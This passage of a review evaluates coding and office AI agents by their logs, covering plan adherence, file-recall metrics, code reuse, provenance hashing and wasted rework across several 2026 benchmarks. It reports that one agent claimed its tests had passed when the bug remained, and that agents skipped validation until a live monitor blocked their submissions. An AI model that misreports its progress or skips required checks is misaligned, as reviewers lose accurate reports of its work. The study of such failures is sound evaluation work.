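Passing runs almost always ended in validation, while failing runs often ended in localization or patching. Failing runs also tended to have larger graphs with more loops. With SWE-agent and Devstral Small, the most common pattern in passing runs on easy tasks was L₂PV (localization, patching, validation). In failing runs, it was L₅ followed by two rounds of patching and validation on easy tasks, and L₃ followed by four rounds on hard tasks. Agents explored more on harder tasks, so difficulty explains part of the overall difference, but the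 contrast on easy tasks suggests that it does not explain all of it.

For Claude Sonnet 4, run size and loops were mostly not useful for telling passing runs from failing ones. The model explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. A limit on steps or loops based on weaker models would flag many of its successful runs.

Changes of direction are also hard to interpret without context. Liu and colleagues call a return to an earlier phase a backtrack, and a move from localization straight to validation a shortcut. They check the result of the last action before each backtrack. If that action failed, they attribute the backtrack to poor reasoning or tool use. Otherwise, they treat it as a normal part of the work.

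In one run on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent edited the code, reread it, and ran its reproduction script. The script showed that the bug was still there, so the agent edited the code again and eventually passed. The string for this run contains a shortcut from reading the code (L) to testing it (V), even though the agent had already made a patch. Claude Sonnet 4 often made the same move, so the word "shortcut" can be misleading.

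The figures on plan violations come from a smaller group of runs. Liu and colleagues took 153 SWE-agent runs with process problems, repeated each one three times, and kept the 86 in which the problems recurred at least twice. The agent looped in all 86 and also violated the plan in half of them. Because the team chose these runs for their problems, that share doesn't apply to runs in general.

The team then ran the same tasks with a live monitor. When an agent tried to submit without validation, for example, the monitor blocked the submission and named the skipped phase. Plan violations fell to about one run in eight, and circular behavior almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues suspect that some agents still skipped the tests because the agents considered their fix sufficient, but the team did not check this explanation.

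Jyu and colleagues built a browser tool for exploring these graphs. It colors the actions by phase, shows which files the agent viewed and edited, and displays the original reasoning, action and result when a user selects a node. The average graph has about 35 nodes. In a trial, five people answered 21 of 25 questions correctly with the tool and 2 of 25 with a command-line viewer. But everyone used the command-line viewer first, and the questions suited a visual tool. For one question, participants had to find a run in which a command appeared at least 20 times, and for another, a result longer than 20,000 characters. A short script could answer both, so the trial does not show whether the tool helps people understand why a run failed.

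### Detecting a missing plan

Comparing a run with the developers' instructions does not show whether the agent made its own plan. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) check for this in *What Resolve Rate Hides* with TraceProbe, a tool that sorts the actions in each log into nine types and applies fixed tests. One test flags a run if the agent writes to files at least five times without first calling a planning or to-do tool.

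The team tested TraceProbe on 2,500 runs from SWE-bench Verified, using five combinations of model and scaffold. The rule flagged 9.1% of passing runs and 13.3% of failing ones. It also flagged 7.0% of runs on tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes and 19.6% on tasks that take more than an hour. Hard tasks fail more often and usually need more edits, so runs on them are more likely to reach the limit of five. The small difference between passing and failing runs may therefore have little to do with planning.

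A bigger problem is that the rule's results can vary widely between scaffolds. On 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it flagged 49.6% of runs in Claude Code and only 0.4% in OpenCode, although both scaffolds used Claude Opus 4.6 and had similar pass rates. Shu and colleagues conclude that such a difference can reflect how a scaffold typically operates and is, by itself, weak evidence about the quality of the work.

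The rule also misses plans written in ordinary text. In the sample file from the Go repository, the agent writes a short plan next to its commands, such as "Create file2.txt." An agent in that scaffold could plan every step without calling a planning tool. A reviewer therefore also needs to check a flagged run's messages and any visible reasoning.

TraceProbe's evidence on skipped validation seems to contradict Liu and colleagues'. One of its rules checks for a recognized validation command among the last five actions and after the final source edit. The command was missing slightly more often from passing runs (63.2%) than from failing ones (58.2%). Different definitions explain part of the conflict, since Liu and colleagues also count reading or writing a test file after a patch as validation.

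Shu and colleagues' detection of checks may also be incomplete. About 38% of all runs had a recognized validation command near the end, but in each of the five combinations the tool recorded a passing validation at any point in fewer than 5% of runs. Since most of the patches were correct, it is more likely that the logs often failed to record passing checks than that the checks almost never passed. Before using such a rule, it would help to check its output by hand on a few runs from the same scaffold.

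### When departing from a plan is right

A plan written before the work begins rests on incomplete information, so a good agent will sometimes change it. In one OpenHands run that Bouzenia and Pradel examined, the agent spent six steps in a repetitive cycle of reading the code for a Django file field. At the seventh it began to reproduce the bug instead, which led it to test and fix the code.

Their broader study covers 120 runs, divided equally among RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, with 2,822 steps in total. About ten of each agent's runs succeeded. The researchers sorted actions into eight categories, such as exploring, generating a fix and running tests, and looked for common sequences of four actions. Successful runs mixed exploration, explanation, fixes and tests, while failed runs more often repeated the same kind of action.

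They also labeled how each action related to the one before it. In RepairAgent's successful runs, 26.1% of consecutive actions changed direction, compared with 16.7% in its failing runs. The difference was smaller for OpenHands, and for AutoCodeRover the share was slightly higher in failing runs. A reviewer should therefore not count every change of direction as a fault. The figures don't show that abandoning a plan helps, however, because these changes include ordinary moves such as going from finding a bug to fixing it.

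Requiring agents to follow the route of earlier successful runs would be even less reliable. Sahoo and colleagues compared passing runs with other successful solutions to the same task. Roughly 53% of the passing runs were orderly but overlapped little with the known routes, so a strict comparison of steps would have marked them down for being unusual.

Separating requirements from choices left to the agent helps a reviewer judge departures from the plan. If the user or a policy requires a step, such as compliance approval before delivery, the agent should not drop it on its own authority. The agent can usually choose the order in which it reads files. When it changes a choice like this, a reviewer can check what it had just learned. A failed test or an unexpected file is a good reason to change course. If the log shows no reason for dropping a planned item, the agent may have forgotten it.

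### Whether the written plan matches the work

Agents usually do what they have just said they will do. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each stated thought with the action that followed, and judged that the two matched in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. Mismatches were more common in failing runs. In OpenHands they made up 3.5% of steps in failing runs and 1.0% in successful ones.

Even one mismatch can set a run back. RepairAgent found a correct patch for a bug in a Java compression library but then, while trying to refine it, submitted an empty fix by mistake. Its actions became confused, and the run continued until step 38. Of RepairAgent's 30 failing runs, 12 contained at least one mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. But the failing runs were almost twice as long, which gave them more opportunities for a mismatch.

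A match between a thought and the next action does not prove that the thought caused the action. It also does not show that the agent is following a plan it wrote 50 steps earlier, because the study compared only neighboring steps. The amount of written reasoning is also a poor guide to how complex the next action will be. Jyu and colleagues found complex commands after brief thoughts and trivial actions after long reasoning.

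The agent's own progress reports need the same caution. In the compression run, RepairAgent wrote at step 5 that its fix had succeeded and all tests had passed, then wrote at step 6 that the bug was still there. A reviewer should therefore count a planned item as done only if the log contains a matching action and a result that supports it. For "test the fix", the log should contain a relevant test run after the last edit and its output. For "update the compliance memo", it should contain a saved version with the new figures.

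## Checking which files the agent found, read and reused

An agent can carry out every phase of its plan on the wrong files. To detect this, a reviewer needs to know which files mattered. For coding tasks, the reviewer can start with the reference patch, which is the change human developers made to fix the same problem. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAJEVAL, a method from Amazon Web Services that compares the files an agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it edited with those in the reference patch.

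### Comparing a run with the reference patch

TRAJEVAL identifies the files (F₀) and functions (H₀) that the reference patch changes. It uses the agent's log to list the files the agent opened (F), the functions it read (R) and the functions it edited (E). Precision is the share of files or functions the agent touched that are also in the patch, and recall is the share of those in the patch that the agent touched.

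- **Search:** precision = |F ∩ F₀| / |F|, recall = |F ∩ F₀| / |F₀|
- **Read:** precision = |R ∩ H₀| / |R|, recall = |R ∩ H₀| / |H₀|
- **Edit:** precision = |E ∩ H₀| / |E|, recall = |E ∩ H₀| / |H₀|

The bars give the number of items in a set, and ∩ picks out the items that two sets share. Suppose a reference patch changes three functions in two files, and an agent attempts the same task and fails:

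| Stage | What the agent did | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Opened 10 files, including both in the patch | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Read | Read 40 functions, including 2 of the 3 | 2/40 = 0.05 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Edit | Edited 4 functions, including 1 of the 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

TRAJEVAL assigns each failed run to the first stage at which recall is below 0.5. If the agent opened too few of the right files, the run is a Search failure. If it opened enough of them but read too few of the right functions, the run is a Read failure. If it read the right code but edited the wrong place, the run is an Edit-Target failure. If recall is at least 0.5 at all three stages and the patch still fails, the run is an Edit-Quality failure. The example is an Edit-Target failure because search and read recall are both at least 0.5 but edit recall is only 0.33.

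The classification does not use precision. The low precision values in the example are typical. In Kim and colleagues' data, agents opened 8 to 12 times as many files and read 17 to 25 times as many functions as the patch required.

A single run's class can depend heavily on the threshold. The example would become an Edit-Quality failure at 0.3 and a Read failure at 0.7. The average reference patch changes only 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, so missing one function can lower recall a lot. For a single run, the class is best used as a hint about where to start reading the log. Totals over many runs are steadier. When Kim and colleagues tried all three thresholds on one scaffold, Edit-Quality remained the largest class for each of the five stronger models.

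### Where the runs failed

The study covers 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. These are the results for failed runs with the SWE-agent scaffold:

| Benchmark and model | Search | Read | Edit-Target | Edit-Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
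| SWE-bench Verified, all seven models | 19.3% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 56.9% |
| PolyBench Verified, GPT-5 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| PolyBench Verified, all seven models | 47.0% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Edit-Quality accounts for 64.7% to 69.1% of the failures of the five stronger models (two versions of GPT-5 and three large Qwen models), and for 60.8% to 67.7% in OpenHands. In a third scaffold, which gives the agent only a command line, the pattern holds for three of the five, but the two Qwen models specialized in coding more often failed at an earlier stage. A better search tool would not have been enough to prevent most of these failures, because the agent had already reached the right functions.

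The Edit-Quality share is probably somewhat too high. When Kim and colleagues examined the 914 Edit-Quality failures from SWE-agent more closely, they classified 161 as edits to the wrong function in the right file and 16 as runs that never edited the file. Neither group fits the definition of the class. Without them, the share for the five stronger models would still be about 53% to 56%. One possible cause is that TRAJEVAL takes function names from the headings inside a patch, which sometimes name the function above the changed lines.

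The published algorithm also counts every edit the agent made, although the formal definition refers to the final patch. A run that fixed the right function and later undid the fix can therefore count as having edited the right place.

On PolyBench, failures shift towards search and reading. Kim and colleagues write that Search became the largest class for every model except GPT-5, but their figures show this for only three of the seven models. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, never used the editing tools on this benchmark, and 99.2% of its failures were Search failures. Excluding it lowers the overall Search share from 47% to about 36%. The larger problem for GPT-5 and the two Qwen coding models was opening the right file without reading the right function. Kim and colleagues suggest that repositories in several languages make files harder to find. PolyBench also draws on different projects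 and types of issue, so language may not be the main cause.

### When a valid fix lies elsewhere

A bug can have more than one correct fix, and an agent that repairs it in a different place from the human developers gets low recall. Kim and colleagues respond that successful agents usually fix a bug in the same place as each other. They found 350 SWE-bench tasks that at least two models had solved. In every task, the successful patches had at least one changed function in common, and in 93.7% of tasks they changed exactly the same functions.

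This reply has two weaknesses. The 350 tasks are easier than average, as the paper acknowledges, and harder ones may allow more varied solutions. Agents can also agree with each other without matching the reference patch. More directly, 106 successful runs (8.6%) had an edit recall below 0.8. Some of these runs fixed only part of what the developers had changed and still passed the tests. Others solved the problem differently. In one Django fix, the agent changed the code for content types, while the reference patch changed the general code for database fields.

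The objection matters less for the main finding than for feedback to an agent. If a failed run was attempting a sound fix in another place, TRAJEVAL would probably put it in Edit-Target or an earlier class, which would make the Edit-Quality share too low. Before telling an agent that it edited the wrong place, a reviewer should check whether a fix there could have worked.

A related objection is that an agent may need to read the functions that call the faulty one, even if it doesn't change them. Kim and colleagues tested a wider reference that added the direct callers and callees of each changed function, along with their files. This made the set of files 11.7 times larger, and average search recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292. Nearly all failures then counted as Search failures, although the models' ranking stayed the same. The wider set is therefore too broad to be useful, but an agent may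 still need to read more than the changed functions.

### Code that an agent needs to read but not change

*ContextBench* (2026) addresses this gap with human judgment. For 1,136 difficult tasks in eight programming languages, experienced developers started from the reference patch and traced the code someone would need to understand to write it. GPT-5 then tried to solve the task from the marked code alone. If at least one of several attempts passed the tests, a second developer removed anything redundant. If none did, other developers marked the code again. The final sets average about four files per task, compared with 1.4 in the patches Kim and colleagues used, partly because ContextBench favored tasks with edits scattered over many files.

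The marked code also varies little between similar solutions. For 82 tasks, the developers took two patches that differed in wording but did the same thing, and derived a set of marked code from each. The two sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95, which is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Because the patches were equivalent, the result is weak evidence about fixes that take a different approach.

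Four models worked on 500 of the tasks in a simple command-line scaffold. GPT-5 covered 61% of the marked lines, but only 30% of the lines it gathered were marked. Of the lines Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered, 53% were marked, but it covered only 31% of all marked lines and solved the fewest tasks.

Reading unneeded files seems to do less harm than missing needed ones. With GPT-5, a scaffold called Prometheus had less than half the file precision of the simple scaffold (0.34 against 0.71) but solved slightly more tasks (51.2% against 47.2%). Low precision is therefore a more reliable sign of extra reading than of poor work. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) likewise treats the share of unlisted files only as a diagnostic, because some of them may be useful but nobody has judged them.

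Agents also leave out relevant code they have already found. ContextBench calls the loss between the code an agent retrieves and the code it finally uses the "usage drop". It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 to 0.44 for Devstral 2. The benchmark asks agents to declare the code they consider essential before they submit, so part of the drop may come from incomplete lists. A log cannot fully show how much, because, as Zhuo and Liu point out, it records what the agent looked at but not which evidence it trusted.

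### Rewriting code that already exists

A duplicate of an existing function can pass every test, but developers then have to fix each bug in both copies. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures this duplication with 75 chains of five tasks, set in five Python libraries. Each task starts a new agent session, but the code from earlier tasks stays in the repository. From the second task on, the instructions list the functions the agent has already written and encourage it to use them.

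A reference solution shows which existing functions the new code could call. The reuse rate is the share of these functions that the agent's code calls directly. For each function the agent did not call, the log shows whether it read any part of that function during the session. If the agent read none of it, the search failed. Otherwise, the agent found the code but did not build on it.

Ma and colleagues tested four models in two scaffolds, for a total of 3,000 tasks. The averages over the eight combinations are:

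| Measure | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing a rewritten function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely changed over the same five tasks. Reading of library functions fell by more than half, but reuse fell by only about three points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents learned how to call these functions from their own earlier code. Low read recall is therefore not always a fault. The agents rarely failed to find their own functions. Every combination read at least 98.9% of them, though this measure is lenient because reading a single line counts.

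The last row of the table is cumulative, so a chain stays in the count once it contains a duplicate. RepoReuse counts an existing function as rewritten if the new code does not call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls. If each chain without a duplicate had a 13.8% chance of gaining one at every task, about 52% would have one by the fifth task. The figures are consistent with duplicates accumulating at a steady rate, and do not show that agents create them more often as the repository grows.

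The team also varied what one agent, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, was told about its earlier work. The agent reused 30.0% of its own functions when given no information, 67.8% when given a short list of their names, inputs and behavior, and 29.2% when given the complete source code. The list came with an instruction encouraging reuse and the source code did not, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the format from that of the instruction. With the list, the agent also explored less, and its recall of library functions fell from 55.5% to 35.1%.

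RepoReuse has the same weakness as other methods that rely on one reference. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions, and the benchmark required them to reuse particular functions, but another good solution might call different ones.

Evidence from real projects points the same way but is narrower. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied 617 pull requests (proposed code changes) in crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that represents code as vectors to compare each new function with the existing ones, and recorded the highest similarity in each pull request. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Duplication may not explain the whole gap, because a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score. In a wider sample of Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' code were no more negative than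 those on people's code, which suggests that reviewers may not notice the repetition.

Duplicated code is present in the final files, so a stricter outcome grader could detect it. The trajectory helps explain the duplication by showing whether the agent found the existing function. An instruction to search the repository first may help an agent that never found the function, but it will do little for one that read it and wrote its own version anyway.

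### Tracing a document to its sources

Office tasks rarely come with a reference patch. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that the request may state only a goal, and the agent has to work out which files matter and which version of a workbook a report depends on. Instead of a reference patch, a reviewer can use a derivation graph, with an arrow from each source to every file built on it.

Ge and colleagues made such a graph for the financial adviser's files. An arrow runs from a PDF of market forecasts to a workbook with figures copied from the PDF, and later portfolio models can build on that workbook. If a portfolio model contains a wrong forecast, a reviewer can follow the arrows back to the first file with the error. The graph also shows which other files may contain the same error.

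Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, turn this idea into a score. Their benchmark has 388 office tasks in five simulated workspaces, which hold 20,476 files in total. For each task, people drew a graph of the essential files, with an average of 4.7 files and 5.1 links. A language model then reconstructs the agent's graph from its log, and the benchmark compares the two. It scores files and links separately with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

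F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a client memo should draw on the forecast workbook and version 2 of a portfolio model, but the agent uses the workbook and version 1. The required graph and the agent's graph each contain three files, including the memo, and share two of them. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so the F1 for files is 0.67. The graphs share one of two links, so the F1 for links is 0.50. An agent that used an unrelated file instead of version 2 would get the same scores, so the reviewer still needs to see which file was wrong. The required graph may also leave out another source that would have worked equally well.

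On average, agents met 43.3% of the requirements in this benchmark, and the best combination of model and scaffold met about 60%. People working with AI tools met 80.7%. Tang and colleagues identify tracing versions and understanding mixed file types as the main difficulties. They also warn that an agent can write a plausible summary from an obsolete file, and someone who reads only the summary could easily miss the error.

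### Checking reads, writes and versions

To check a figure in a document, a reviewer can find the step where the agent wrote it and then look for the last time the agent read the source before that step.

| What the log shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the source before writing | The figure came from another file, the model's memory or a guess |
| It read an old version when a newer one existed | The figure was out of date when the agent wrote it |
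| It read the current version, but the source changed before delivery | The document became out of date and the agent did not update it |
| It read the current version, which has a different figure | The agent misread or miscopied the source, or changed the figure |
| It read the current version, which has the same figure | The source supports the figure, but may be the wrong source for the task |

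An agent may open a file without reading the part it needs, because a tool may return only the beginning of a long workbook. The result in the log should therefore contain the relevant page or sheet. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether its revision is current, and whether it supports the claim. It adds that when several agents repeat a reading of the same logbook entry, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

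File names and dates are weak evidence of which version of a file an agent used. A hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, is more reliable because it changes when any character changes. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that logs the hashes of the files each action reads or writes. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. The software marks files as current, stale or unverified, and flags notebook entries that cite a file whose contents have since changed. For example, if an agent corrects a chart after describing it in the notebook, a reviewer can see from the flag that the description needs checking.

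An agent's file use is harder to track when it runs a script than when it uses ordinary file tools. K-Dense BYOK compares the working folder before and after a script runs, which can detect files that the script changed but not those it only read. To find the script's inputs, a reviewer has to examine its code or use a tool that traces every file a program opens. K-Dense BYOK labels the links it gets from the comparison "observed", or "inferred" if a neighboring step could have caused the change. It labels links "declared" if only the model's output supports them. The company's own evaluation did not test how accurate the log is.

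Office agents often search a text copy of a document but edit the original, so the copy can become outdated. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a column definition in one version of a workbook, edits another version and submits a file that conflicts with its own evidence. The paper's system stores the hash of the original with each text copy. When the agent edits a cell in a budget, the stored hash no longer matches the original's, and the system marks the copy as stale until it has made a new one.

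In tests on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, agents with access to both originals and text copies scored 8.3 to 12.1 percentage points higher than agents with only the less useful of the two. This supports giving agents both views, but the tests didn't isolate the effect of the stale labels, because every condition with text copies included the labels and agents had no need to edit the fixed collection of bulletins. Hua and colleagues also found that agents scored higher on 57 file-editing tasks when they could inspect their changes before submitting.

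## Telling useful revision from wasted rework

Saved file versions show what an agent read and wrote, and whether its later edits improved the work. Agents rarely get a long task right at the first attempt, so a reviewer should expect revisions. The number of edits alone is a poor measure of their value. A useful revision responds to new evidence and brings the file closer to the goal. Wasted rework repeats, undoes or damages earlier work without making such progress.

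### Judging an edit by its effect

Suppose an agent fixes the Django username bug less directly than in the six-step run. A script tests whether each of the two validators rejects a name ending in a line break.

| Version | What the agent changed | Evidence it had just seen | Validators that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | None | 0 of 2 |
| 1 | Corrected the ASCII pattern | The script confirmed the bug | 1 of 2 |
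| 2 | Corrected the Unicode pattern | The script still accepted a Unicode name | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Moved both patterns into one shared line, with the old dollar sign | None | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | Restored version 2 | The script failed for both names | 2 of 2 |

The change from version 1 to version 2 is a useful revision. Version 3 is a regression because it breaks something that worked. In version 4, the agent responds to evidence and repairs the damage. That edit is right, but versions 3 and 4 together gain nothing. The final file is the same as in the six-step run.

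The reason for an edit matters as well as its effect. An agent may try a sensible fix, learn from a failed test that the cause lies elsewhere, and remove the fix. The file ends up unchanged, but the agent has ruled out one explanation. If it tries the same fix again, it learns nothing new.

### Measuring rework from file versions

One simple measure is how much of the agent's work survives:

survival rate = lines the agent added that remain in the final files / all lines the agent added

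In the example, the agent adds one line in each of the first two versions, three in version 3 (the shared pattern and two lines that use it) and two in version 4. Only the two lines from version 4 remain, so the survival rate is 2/7, or 0.29. A reviewer can use a low rate to decide where to look, but it does not prove waste, since agents often add temporary print statements to find a bug and then delete them. Wrong lines can also survive, so a high rate does not prove quality.

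Full reversions are easy to find by comparing file hashes. If version 4 has the same hash as version 2, the agent has returned the file to an earlier state, and any wasted work happened between those versions. Counting "undo" commands would miss most reversions because agents usually reverse an edit by writing another one. In the 500 SWE-agent runs that Kim and colleagues collected for Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-bench Verified, the model replaced text 2,748 times and used the undo command twice. A partial reversion leaves a different hash, so a reviewer also needs to compare the changed lines.

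A repeated failed action uses the same tool and arguments as an earlier action that failed, when nothing relevant has changed in between. Rerunning a test after an edit does not count. Neither does retrying a download that timed out, because the fault may have been temporary.

An evaluator can find regressions by running the same checks on every saved version and looking for checks that pass and later fail. The gap between the best version and the final one shows how much the agent lost. Some intermediate versions will fail for good reasons, such as when a change to one file needs a matching change in another that the agent has not made yet, so it is better to test the versions at which the agent paused to check its work.

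### Correct code that agents later spoiled

Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in the 914 SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that had edited the right functions, by their search, read and edit measures, and still failed. They sorted the runs into five themes:

| Theme | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right code, then churned or spoiled it ("Coherence Collapse") | 363 | 39.7% |
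| Edited the right place with faulty logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Edited the wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Left the fix incomplete or missed an edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| Read the right file but never edited it | 16 | 1.8% |

In 266 of the runs in the first theme, the agent edited the relevant file at least three times and, by the paper's definition, none of those edits survived. In the other 97, an intermediate edit resembled the reference patch, but a later edit overwrote or corrupted it.

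GPT-5's attempt to fix a Django bug in reading two-digit years illustrates the first group. The agent found the right file but replaced the faulty date logic with a wrong approach. Six turns later it reverted that edit and restructured the code. Its next two edits failed because they tried to replace text it had already removed. It then gave up on the file, and its final patch changed an unrelated part of Django.

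A run by Qwen3-32B belongs to the second group. The task was to stop Django from adding a length check to a text field with no maximum length. At turn 34 the agent wrote exactly the fix in the reference patch. Fourteen steps later it attempted the same fix again by replacing a larger block of text, and accidentally deleted a neighboring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

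Kim and colleagues compared each of the 97 spoiled edits with the reference patch, block by block. Five matched exactly apart from whitespace, 25 were near matches, 66 were partial matches and one was different, so "nearly correct" fairly describes about a third of them. The damaging edit came a median of six steps after the good one.

The 39.7% figure is less reliable than these individual cases. Kim and colleagues assigned the labels with a fixed rule based on how much the agent's edits overlap with the reference patch and how many edits it makes to the relevant files. The published rule does not include a check for whether those edits survive into the final patch, although the definitions depend on it. A run with three wrong edits that all remain in the final patch could therefore count as churn.

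In one of the paper's examples, a task on the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 correctly changed an import, then made a second edit that contained an error. Kim and colleagues describe this as corrupting a correct patch. But the reference patch also changes the code that uses the import, and GPT-5's correct first edit was still there at the end. More accurately, GPT-5 got one half of the fix right and the other half wrong.

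A second author labeled 100 of the runs without seeing the rule's results. When the themes were grouped into three broad classes, the author and the rule agreed on 90 runs. In the other ten, the author saw a collapse where the rule did not, which suggests that the rule undercounts. However, the author worked from category definitions in the same appendix as the rule, so this check may not reveal the rule's lack of a test for survival. When the team varied the rule's thresholds, the share ranged from 36% to 56%.

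The paper also calls spoiled work the largest theme on both of its benchmarks, but in its own figures for PolyBench Verified, faulty logic is slightly more common, at 33.9% against 32.3%. Faulty logic also narrowly leads for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified. Spoiled work is clearly a common way to fail, but it may not be the main one for the stronger models in the study.

Run length explains only part of the pattern. Repeated, unsuccessful editing occurred in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter, though such editing also makes a run longer. The share of runs in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct edit stayed at about 10% to 11% regardless of length, so an agent can ruin a good fix well before it is likely to run short of context.

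### Two attempts at a remedy

If agents destroy correct work, a scaffold could save each version that passes the tests and protect it from later edits. To test this idea, Kim and colleagues submitted the five edits that matched the reference patch to the benchmark's grader, and all five passed.

This result proves very little, because the reference patch passes the tests by design and an exact copy of it should pass too. The test confirms that five agents had a correct fix and lost it, but no agent ran with the safeguard in place. The five cases are about 0.5% of the 914 failures, and the total would be only 3.3% even if all 25 near matches would also have passed. The team tried to test those 25, but errors in rebuilding the patches made the results unreliable.

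A working version would also have to recognize a correct fix when it appeared. The simplest design in the paper runs the benchmark's hidden tests after each edit to a relevant file, which could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. An agent in ordinary use does not have those tests. The project's existing tests may pass both before and after the fix, so they cannot always identify the version to save. A script that reproduces the bug would be a better signal, if the agent has written a correct one.

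In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues listed, for each task, the files that at least three of six models other than GPT-5 had opened. Whenever GPT-5 opened one of these files, the scaffold notified it that the file was relevant. GPT-5's pass rate on the 500 tasks rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. It solved 39 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 24 that it had previously solved.

If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the evidence of a benefit is weak. It also comes from only one model in one scaffold. About half of the listed files were not in the reference patch, so some messages may have misled the agent. The gain was 4.6 points when the team used the reference patch to choose the files, but that patch isn't available for a new bug.

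The consensus experiment also does not test a remedy for rework, because it confirms which file to look at and the agents in the 39.7% had already found the right file. A gain could come from better searching or from more confidence in the right location, and the paper does not report whether GPT-5 overwrote fewer correct edits.

### Waste in runs that pass

Sahoo and colleagues measured waste in successful runs with AgentLens. They count five categories:

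- **Regression loops:** the agent repeatedly falls back from a later phase of the work to an earlier one.
- **Blind retries:** it repeats similar actions without working out why they failed.
- **Redundant steps:** it does something again that it has no need to repeat.
- **Unnecessary exploration:** it inspects files outside the known solutions to the task.
- **Cyclic patterns:** it goes through the same sequence of actions more than once.

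AgentLens does not count a pattern as waste if it also appears in the other successful runs it uses as a reference. Sahoo and colleagues then compared the 229 passing runs with the highest process scores and the 122 with the lowest:

| Category | Share of best runs | Share of weakest runs | Steps wasted, best | Steps wasted, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% | 18.6 | 7.1 |
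| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The paper emphasizes blind retries, which waste 11.4 steps per instance in the weakest runs and 2.7 in the best. Its appendix instead defines these figures as averages per run with at least one instance. Under either definition, blind retries are about equally common in both groups but last much longer in the weakest runs. A reviewer would learn more from how long a series of retries lasts than from whether one occurs.

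Some of this difference follows from how AgentLens scores runs. The process score penalizes blind retries, so a run with a long series of them is more likely to end up in the weakest group. The comparison therefore isn't independent evidence that blind retries are a sign of poor work.

Every category of waste is more common in the best runs than in the weakest, and regression loops are more than twice as common. Multiplying each share by its wasted steps and adding the results gives about 13 wasted steps per run in the best group and 7 in the weakest. Length may explain part of the difference, because a longer run has more chances to contain each kind of waste. Many of the weakest runs are short, including 19 in which the agent made a quick fix without verifying it and had no counted waste.

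A low waste count can mean that an agent worked efficiently or that it skipped the checking that leads to revisions. Dividing wasted steps by the length of the run would make comparisons between runs fairer, but an agent that submitted its first guess would still get a perfect score.

### Errors that agents never go back to repair

Failing to revise can do more harm than revising too much, especially when later work builds on earlier work. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) studies this with software features that developers had extended over time. In one task, the agent adds a command that starts a run, then a second command that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and later extends the feature to accept files. A mistake in the first command can break everything after it.

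The benchmark has 73 such tasks with 263 stages, taken from 53 code repositories. An agent works through each task in one continuous session and receives each stage's specification only when it reaches that stage. Hidden tests check the code after every stage, but the agent never sees the results, and nobody restores the code after a failure. A final set of tests checks the whole feature.

Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages on average but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features. Of the 525 runs that failed at least one stage, only 14 had a fully working feature at the end.

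To find out why, Wang and colleagues examined each stage that followed a failed one. Three language models independently judged whether the agent had missed the earlier failure, noticed it without repairing it, or repaired it, and the majority decided the label. One author labeled 60 of these stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 56. One of the three models, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents under test, though it could not decide a label alone.

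The agents missed the earlier failure in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those (68%). This suggests that agents can often correct an error once they see it, but the errors they noticed may have been the easiest to fix.

Missed errors appear to harm later work. Agents passed the tests for new behavior in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and in 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Weaker agents and harder tasks have more failures in both earlier and later stages, which could explain some of the gap. But the gap appears for each agent separately, and when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. The judges traced 72.9% of failed later stages wholly or partly to an earlier defect.

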